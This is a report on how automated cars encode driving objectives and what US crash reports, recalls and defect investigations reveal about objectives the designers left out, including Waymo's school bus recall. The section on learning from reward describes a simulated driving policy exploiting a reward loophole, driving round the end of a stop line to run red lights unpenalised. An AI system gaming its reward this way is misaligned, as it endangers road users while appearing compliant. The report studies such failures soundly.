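# What incident records of automated cars show about objectives their designers left unspecified

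## How automated cars make decisions and what the public records contain

In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a defect. Some of its driverless cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that the cars were in the way. The notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is one of the public records that US law requires about software that drives cars on public roads. Some of these records describe cases in which the software chose an action that people did not want.

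An unspecified objective is something people want from a driver that is missing from the system's rules, cost function or training signal, or is ranked wrongly there. In the school bus case, the software's objectives included both waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way, but it wrongly put keeping out of the way first.

### Specification, perception and prediction failures

A specification failure occurs when the system perceives the scene well enough but its rules, penalties or training favour the wrong action. Suppose a car meets a funeral procession at a junction. It detects every vehicle, correctly predicts that each will keep moving slowly, and pulls in behind the hearse, because its software rewards progress and penalises collisions but contains nothing about funeral processions.

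In a perception failure, the system does not detect or recognise something it needs to act on. For example, a car might drive over a fallen kerbstone at night because the software did not detect it. In a prediction failure, the system misjudges what another road user will do next. The car might detect a cyclist, expect her to ride straight on, and begin to overtake just as she turns across its path.

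Different kinds of failure need different repairs. More training images of debris might fix the kerbstone case but would not help with the funeral. Many incidents in the records are failures of perception or prediction and are not evidence about objectives. Some events combine several kinds of failure. In the school bus recall, for example, Waymo traced the behaviour to a new method of predicting other road users that triggered a badly ranked feature.

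### From sensors to steering

Waymo (2024) described its software in the order long standard in the field: perception, prediction and planning. Waymo's cars carry cameras, which can read signs and the colour of traffic lights; lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser pulses; radar, which tracks speed and works through rain and fog; and microphones. Perception software turns the signals from these sensors into a description of the scene, such as a van, a pedestrian and a red light ahead. Prediction software assigns likely future movements to everything that can move. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering and braking.

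In the older form of this chain, neural networks handled much of the perception and engineers wrote the planner by hand. Such a rule-based planner generates candidate paths, discards any that break a fixed rule, and scores the rest with a cost function, a formula that gives each path a number. It then picks the path with the lowest score.

Suppose engineers program a car to choose the manoeuvre with the fewest penalty points, with 4 points for driving through a puddle, 10 for crossing into the oncoming lane and 2 for each second of delay. When a puddle covers its lane, the car drives through it for 4 points rather than steering round it for 12 (one crossing and one second of delay), even on an empty road with a clear view. If the engineers raise the puddle penalty to 15 points, the car steers round it, even on a blind bend, because the formula doesn't account for how far the car can see.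 The formula also has no penalty for soaking a pedestrian on the pavement.

### The move to learned driving at Tesla and Waymo

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, uses a puddle of this kind to argue that engineers should not write such formulas at all. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described how a rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles. The right choice depends on oncoming traffic, visibility and the rest of the scene, so no set of independent rules will settle it. Elluswamy (2025) had given the general reason a few months earlier in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, saying that Tesla had worked on separate modules and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". Even when to start braking for an obstacle depends on speed, comfort and patience,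 and varies with the situation.

Tesla uses a learned driving policy, in which a single neural network takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next action. Elluswamy roughly estimates that thirty seconds of input contains about two billion tokens (the small units into which a network divides its data), while the output contains about two, one for steering and one for acceleration. Tesla engineers no longer specify how heavily to penalize driving through a puddle. The network has to learn this from examples of driving and from rewards in training.

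Elluswamy has also written that training on human data gives the cars "values that are aligned with what humans value", in a post that Teslarati reproduced in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. This is more a hope than a finding. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy (2026) said that some human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason". If so, imitation alone cannot supply the right values, and much depends on which examples Tesla selects and what it rewards. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reported that the company had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties, to handle rare cases better. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy said the check for this kind of training was that the simulated car goes a very long time without hitting anything. But a car can fail to do many of the things people want from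 a driver without causing a collision, as when Waymo's cars drove past the school buses and hit no one.

Waymo has moved in the same direction but has not adopted a single network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two front ends. One fuses data from all the sensors for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained on images and text, for scenes that require some understanding. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside lanes that are physically clear, where the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Another learned component, the "World Decoder", uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectories. It thus combines prediction and planning, which were separate steps in the older chain.

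Waymo trains this system partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, using another model, the Critic, to grade the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic grades safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness in turns and comfort in braking. This is a rough list of what the company grades for. Anything people want from the car that the Critic does not grade would have to reach the training another way, such as through the feedback from riders and communities that Waymo also uses.

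Waymo still applies hand-specified requirements at the end of its chain, where a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a plain list of rules, but it can enforce only the requirements that someone has put into it. Waymo does not explain in either post which laws the layer covers or what happens when two of them conflict.

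The choice of design affects what an outsider can learn after an incident. In the older chain, an investigator could examine the detected objects, then the predicted movements, then the costs, and see where things went wrong. Waymo still keeps objects and lanes as explicit data between its learned parts, and says it rejected a pure end-to-end network because of the risk of "black box failures". Elluswamy replies that Tesla's network can also report objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words when engineers ask for them, and that engineers can use these outputs to trace a bad action to a misunderstanding. This is a reasonable point, but the outputs are optional while the car is driving, and the network's ability to report a school bus doesn't show that the bus influenced its steering. Both companies are also describing their own products, and each has a commercial interest in defending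 its design.

### Automated driving systems and driver assistance

US reporting rules depend on who is responsible for the driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which governs federal crash reports, uses the driving automation scale from SAE, an engineering standards body. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5. It can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis, though at Level 3 a human must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, times and other conditions in which its developer designed it to work. A prototype counts as an ADS even with a safety operator at the wheel. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time in some circumstances, while a human driver stays fully engaged.

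Tesla runs both supervised and unsupervised systems. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving software, with a footnote that the supervised product "does not make the vehicle autonomous". It also lists unsupervised robotaxis in six Texas and Florida metropolitan areas. Elluswamy presents the two as products of the same software, so the legal line between them marks a difference in responsibility and not necessarily in how the car decides. The difference still affects the evidence, because a supervising driver who brakes in time can hide a missing objective, and when the driver does not brake, the crash has a human cause as well as a software one.

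### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required the manufacturers and operators named in its order to report crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Physical contact by the automated car is not necessary, since a car that allegedly contributed to someone else's collision counts as involved. A media report or a lawsuit is enough to start the clock, whether or not the company has verified the facts. The deadlines depend on the outcome and on the type of system:

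| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
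| Lesser damage, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

These are the rules as NHTSA amended them, effective June 2025. Previously, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and ADS companies had to report every crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline had obliged companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not begin to follow up for several days. The agency also dropped duplicate reports of the same crash, monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, and some of the fields on the form. It now estimates the yearly paperwork at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. A fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds rather than better driving.

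A report identifies the vehicle and gives the severity of injuries, the damage, the car's movement before the crash, whether the system was engaged, and a narrative of the incident. NHTSA publishes most of this but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These three items would help most in distinguishing a specification failure from a perception failure. The agency asks companies to keep such claims narrow and does not have to accept them. When a claim covers the whole narrative, the public learns very little about why the crash happened.

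The order covers only crashes, which is a larger gap for the purposes of this report. A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anything generates no crash report.

### Recall notices

Recalls can fill some of that gap. Federal law treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in it must file a notice (a Part 573 report) even if there has been no crash. In the notice, the manufacturer states how many vehicles or systems are affected, describes the defect and the risk, lists the events that led to its decision, and explains the remedy. For software, the remedy is usually an update, and the manufacturer may file the notice after installing it. Waymo, for example, had updated every affected car more than three weeks before it submitted the school bus notice.

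Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank and put its explanation in the description of the defect, so a reader who looks only at the "cause" field will miss it. The explanation is unusually informative, but it is Waymo's own account of its software, and the company decided how long and detailed to make it.

A recall can also rest on a breach of a federal safety standard, but those standards have set few requirements for driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was still working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. Until such requirements exist, companies and NHTSA have to argue over whether a behaviour poses an unreasonable risk.

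### Federal defect investigations

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens its own inquiries and writes the public summaries. Anyone can also request an inquiry by filing a defect petition, which the office grants or denies. In October 2026 it opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The summary, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes and gives three video links as the petitioner's evidence. The allegation is untested at this stage. Even if the videos are accurate, they cannot show why the cars sped. A car might speed past a school because it missed the sign, or because it read the sign but its training gave the limit too little weight.

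The office can open a preliminary evaluation without a petition, to find out how widespread a problem is and whether it needs further investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one that was prompted by a news report, with no crash or injury on file. The office set out to examine how Waymo had designed its system to comply with school bus laws, which is a question about specification, and how well the system followed them.

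If the concern remains, the office can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which staff examine the suspected defect in more technical depth, request more data and sometimes run tests. The case then ends in a recall, or the office closes it without one. The office can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy in an earlier recall worked. At each stage, the public can read the opening and closing summaries and parts of the correspondence, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold business secrets from the material they submit, which often includes the technical answers.

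### The National Transportation Safety Board and California

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that picks a small number of road crashes to study in depth. Its investigators collect vehicle logs, interview staff and publish much of the underlying evidence. The board then states a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or fine anyone. The manufacturer usually takes part in the fact-finding and supplies much of the technical data, so the board relies partly on the company for evidence, though it writes the conclusions itself. When an NTSB report reconstructs second by second what the software detected, readers can tell the kinds of failure apart much more reliably than they can from a crash form.

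California has collected its own records since it began licensing tests of automated cars. Testing regulations that took effect in 2014 required companies to report every collision, including minor ones, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Companies also had to file annual reports of their disengagements, the events in which the driver or the system switched off the automated mode, with the miles driven and a description of the circumstances. They had to report only disengagements that followed a technical failure or that safe operation required, and each company decided which ones qualified. A second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, regulates robotaxis as a passenger service and collects periodic reports on their trips.

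## Ways of writing down what a driving system should do

Engineers can specify how a car should drive in four main ways: imposing fixed rules, adding up weighted penalties, ranking rules by priority, or training a policy on human driving or on rewards. Most working systems combine these, as Waymo does when it checks a learned planner's trajectories against written constraints. Each method omits or misranks something people want, in its own way.

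### Fixed rules and the safe following distance

The best-known set of fixed rules for automated cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes one. Under their five rules, the car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

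They turn the first rule into a formula for the gap that a car must keep from the car in front. The formula assumes a bad case: the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars still don't touch. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and *B* the hardest braking expected of the front car. The safe distance *d* is then:

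*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The table shows the formula worked through with both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance covered at the starting speed before the rear car responds | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
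| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | The rear car's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 55.13 m | 36.75 m |
| −*u*² / 2*B* | The front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour | −25.00 m | −25.00 m |
| *d* | Safe distance | 40.38 m | 22.00 m |

The two columns differ only in how hard the designer assumes the rear car will brake, yet one gap is nearly twice the other. If the rear car keeps a gap of 22 metres and brakes at only 4 m/s² when the front car stops hard, it will hit the front car at about 12 m/s. A gap of 40 metres is safer but takes up more road, and other drivers will pull into it. The designer who chooses this parameter is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

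Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. If designers set no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary (65 metres in the first column), and traffic can't flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) develops the point about ice. If a slippery surface cut the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car still had grip, the formula would require about 206 metres. Few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance, but adjusting the distance requires the car to measure the road surface correctly.

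RSS includes a proof, based on these assumptions, that a car will never hit the car in front if it begins the prescribed braking whenever the gap becomes unsafe. The proof holds as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. It covers only what the rules cover, so a car could keep every safe distance and still block an ambulance.

The Mobileye researchers argue for rules partly on statistical grounds. They put the risk of a fatal crash at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They call this approach "naive at best". They also want accountability, writing that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".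 The mileage argument is strongest for deaths, which are rare, and weaker for minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure over far fewer miles.

Engineers can also put such rules around a planner they cannot fully inspect. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex planner drives until the gap falls below the safe distance. A simple controller then carries out the prescribed response and returns control once the gap is comfortably safe again. Researchers have continued to adapt RSS to new uses, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

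### Weighted costs and the crashes they tolerate

A weighted cost function combines every consideration into a single number, so a large enough gain on one can always make up for a loss on another. Reinforcement learning does the same with the sign reversed, training a policy to maximise a reward. The weights set exchange rates between, for example, minutes and injuries, though designers rarely describe them that way.

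Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out some of these exchange rates in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 research papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, usually after asking the authors for missing information. They also proposed eight sanity checks. Four identify definite faults: rewards for a style of driving rather than its results, a preference for outcomes that people agree are worse, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn. The other four identify warning signs: missing considerations, considerations counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task.

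Thirteen of the 19 papers failed the first check because they rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher score. In one of them, as they describe it, each metre of progress earned one point while total collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route scored about 501, compared with zero for a parked car.

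The remaining two reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash, so the researchers asked how often a car could crash before these functions favoured leaving it parked. One came from a paper on crossing junctions. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. Waiting out the full 20 seconds scored −1, a successful four-second crossing scored 0.8, and a crash halfway scored −10.1. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when:

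−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so a crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under this reward function, compared with one every 1.02 km under the other. By the researchers' rough estimate, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far as the 1.02 km between crashes. None of the nine functions required safer driving than one crash every 1.02 km, although one was written for a racing game and shouldn't be held to the standard of real roads.

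These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but better assumptions are unlikely to close a gap of that size. They also don't predict how often a trained car would crash, since a skilled policy still scores more by avoiding every collision. The exchange rate matters when the car can earn some other reward by driving less safely, such as the reward for crossing a junction sooner.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. A policy crashes constantly early in training, so a large penalty can teach it not to drive at all. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained only with collision penalties ended up almost stationary, and that a richer reward with a large collision penalty produced comfortable but often over-cautious driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving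 improves.

Hand-set weights were still common in 2025 and 2026. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a base penalty of 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and 1.2 for leaving the road, along with more than a dozen other settings. How these trade off depends on how often each one applies. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) doesn't let good driving offset the worst outcomes within a scoring period. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and any stretch with a collision or a clear departure from the road gets −5.

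The missing considerations are the most relevant here. As Knox and colleagues point out, anything a reward function leaves out has no effect on the score. But adding the missing item isn't always simple, even for something as basic as progress. If a function gives equal reward for every metre towards the destination, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can fix problems that appear in testing, but it does little for situations the tests never included.

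### Priority orders and incomparable rules

In a priority order, following a lower-ranked rule can't compensate for breaking a higher-ranked one. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane, no amount of lane-keeping can make up for a worse collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of this idea developed for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

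A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better.

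The ranking can be incomplete. Two rules may have a strict order, share the same rank, or be incomparable, meaning nobody has said how they relate. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. It also shows that a weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules the same rank, and a strict priority order corresponds to ranking every rule above or below every other.

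Censi and colleagues illustrate incomparability with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out over the lane boundary. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Staying in the lane and leaving enough space around obstacles come between them, with neither ranked above the other. The rulebook ranks stopping last because it does worse on the top rule than either way around the obstacle. It doesn't rank squeezing past against swinging out, since each breaks a middle rule that the other keeps.

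A planner still has to pick a path, so developers add rankings until the order is complete. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and otherwise stays in its lane and passes with less room. The nuTonomy researchers see leaving some rankings open at first as an advantage, because regulators could fix the ones that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. This works well when nobody cares about the rankings left open. If people do care about one of them, an objective has gone unspecified, and an engineer or the planner's default has decided it for them.

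Even a complete ranking of rules can contain a choice that many people would dispute. In one simulated test, the nuTonomy car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. A crash was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not make such choices alone, and want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

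Strict priority can also be too rigid. If clearance always outranks comfort, a car may brake violently to gain a centimetre of space. If the top rule counts even the smallest chance of a collision, staying parked ranks above every trip. Work such as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) therefore extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. The right order also depends on the driving context, so *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with ranked rules, describes its rankings as baselines only. In Waymo's school bus defect, the ranking was wrong for the situation.

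The number of rules also grows quickly. Censi and colleagues had about 15 in their production software in 2019, and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and regarded the order of all the other groups of rules as open to discussion.

### Objectives learned from human driving

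Imitation learning avoids much of this work. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers train a network on recordings of what a driver could observe until its actions match the driver's as closely as possible. The network can learn to give a wobbling cyclist extra room from a driver who does so, without an engineer having to think of it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya and Wulfe, 2020) recommends imitation for tasks where the cost function is "unknown or difficult to specify", and argues that human driving is one of them. Elluswamy makes much the same case for Tesla's network.

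However, the network is trained to match the demonstrations, not to obey the law, so if drivers habitually follow too closely, a network that does the same gets a perfect score. Drivers often do follow too closely. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recorded traffic against formal versions of the rules. In the German recordings, drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, and in both the German and Chinese data roughly one lane change in four left too little space for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed driving data released by Waymo and found that just over half of drivers kept strictly to a safe-distance rule, and most of the others broke it only slightly. Some of the apparent violations came from errors in the data, such as vehicles recorded as overlapping.

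*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) tested whether a driving policy trained on demonstrations followed the UK Highway Code. The policy followed the safe-speed rule in 98% to 100% of cases in clear weather, in poor visibility and on wet or bending roads, but in only 43.6% of cases on icy roads. According to the paper, the policy had learned to match its demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules. Further training that rewarded following the rules raised compliance on icy roads to 100%. The same method raised compliance with another rule by only two to four percentage points and never achieved full compliance.

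Developers can remove bad examples before training, but they then need a standard for what counts as bad, which means writing rules again. Good examples can also be scarce where they matter most. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) observes that driving logs are mostly smooth lane-keeping and contain few of the moments at lights and stop lines when a rule determines the right action. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two end-to-end driving models that ran red lights even in clear, sunny weather.

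Imitation has other weaknesses that have little to do with objectives. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that small errors can take a car into situations its demonstrators never encountered, where its behaviour becomes unpredictable. *IGDrivSim* (2024) found that a simulated car learns poorly from human examples when it cannot observe what the human could. For example, a driver may slow down for a child whom the car's sensors miss, so the recording shows braking for no apparent reason.

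### Objectives learned from reward

A car can also learn by trial and error in simulation, without human examples. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. Many copies of the same policy drove together. They gained reward for reaching points along their routes and keeping to their lanes, and lost it for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light.

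Researchers examined 110 red-light violations in a standard simulator. In about 16% of them, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, gone around the end of the stop line and driven through the junction without a penalty, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which counted as a violation in the test but not in training.

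Running a stop sign carried no penalty, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the far more common give-way signs and the researchers did not want the car to stop at every give-way line. The policy stopped mainly when other traffic required it. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Pedestrian crossings had no reward of their own either. At crossings in Tartu, the car stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of cases.

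These are unusually clear specification failures because the simulator gave the policy the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians and stop lines. They are weaker evidence of how larger systems would behave. The networks had only about 600,000 parameters, and Gigaflow, an earlier system about ten times larger and trained with what seems to have been a similar reward, ran very few red lights.

Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with a further penalty for driving through a junction on red. They have no such fix for give-way lines because they have not found a general way to decide whether a car has yielded. Designers could instead train a reward function on human judgements, but Knox and colleagues warn that there is no apparent way to check it without already knowing the right one.

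### Why traffic law is hard to formalise

Parts of traffic law, though not all of it, translate well into a specification. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes how researchers have put German motorway rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A computer can then check whether, and by what margin, a planned path satisfies a rule such as stopping before the junction at a red light.

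Translating traffic law into formal rules often means adding things the law doesn't contain. German law requires a driver, in general, to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To make this checkable, *SanDRA* (2025), a system for automated driving decisions, uses a formula with a reaction time and a braking rate for each vehicle. The law doesn't give these numbers, and whoever chooses them makes the same judgement about risk as in RSS.

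Some legal duties are open standards, such as the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reasonable follows changing social norms, and that courts clarify it case by case after accidents have happened. The researchers offer RSS as one interpretation of the duty, but a court could interpret it differently.

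Exceptions cause a different problem. A driver may have good reason to cross a solid line, for example to avoid a crash. Engineers can try to list the exceptions, but each one needs its own conditions, such as how serious the danger must be, how clear the other lane must be, and whether the car could have waited. Or they can rank the rules so that lower-priority ones give way in a conflict, as some systems in the survey do, but then they have to get the ranking right.

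People at the scene can also change what the law requires. A police officer's signal generally overrides a traffic light, so "stop at red" means "stop at red unless someone with authority waves you on". To follow this rule, a car must recognise the officer, understand the gesture and know that the gesture is meant for it. A mistake could be a perception failure or a specification failure, and the two would look the same from outside the car.

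The rules also vary by place, change on set dates and apply in combination. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that whether a single left turn is legal can depend on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules together. They describe hand-written logical rules as effective in narrow settings but slow to build, laborious to update and hard to extend to complex traffic.

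### Language models that interpret traffic rules

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a system that uses language models such as GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. This saves labour, but the model still has to resolve ambiguities in the text, and someone has to check how it did so.

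Jian and colleagues worked on an earlier step, finding which rules apply to a given scene. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a language model to match each one to a catalogue of 227 road features and conditions. Without special training, the model found about 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were right. It tended to add features that often occur with the ones mentioned, so it also matched a provision about traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings. After the researchers trained a short set of extra inputs for each catalogue item, 76% of the proposed matches were right, and the model still found 95% of the correct ones.

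The system then derived what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road conditions. It scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of word overlap with the requirements people had written, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. The system is a large improvement but still too inaccurate to govern a car unchecked. Its model had only eight billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

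Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 automated cars from research institutions in a Chinese driving competition, held on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. The researchers suspect that many of the cars represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, with no information about who has priority, which would be a specification failure. But the monitor recorded only how the vehicles moved, so some violations may have occurred because a car failed to detect a marking or misjudged another vehicle.

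Other systems let a language model suggest an action and use formal rules to check it. *SanDRA* uses this design because a model may misread traffic rules that appear only in its prompt. In *SafeAuto* (2025), a final logic check cut the share of rule-breaking actions from 5.9% to 4.5% on one driving dataset. Such a checker will also block justified exceptions that its rules don't include. If the safe way past a crashed lorry is across a solid line, the checker would block that route even if the language model suggested it. Jian and colleagues leave such exceptions to future work.

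## What robotaxi recall notices say went wrong

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed at least 13 recalls of their driving software between February 2024 and November 2026. Some filings are detailed enough to show whether the software made a wrong prediction or a wrong choice. NHTSA's form has no field for the kind of failure, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the defect described. Tesla's recalls of supervised driver assistance are not included.

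| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Defect described | Remedy | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Misjudged how a vehicle towed at an angle would move | New software | Prediction |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Could hit poles standing within the road | New software and new map | Specification or perception |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Unexpected hard braking | New software | Unclear |
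| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Too confident that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going | New software | Prediction |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | New software | Perception or specification |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Could move off without detecting a person lying beside the car | New software | Perception |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Drove on from stopped school buses while their lights were flashing | New software | Specification, triggered by a change in prediction |
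| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions | Two software updates | Mixed |
| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Interim: limits on where and when cars drive | Probably specification |
| July 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Interim: no freeways | Specification, perception or both |
| July 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | New software | Perception |
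| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Interim: no freeways | Unclear |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | New software | Specification or perception |

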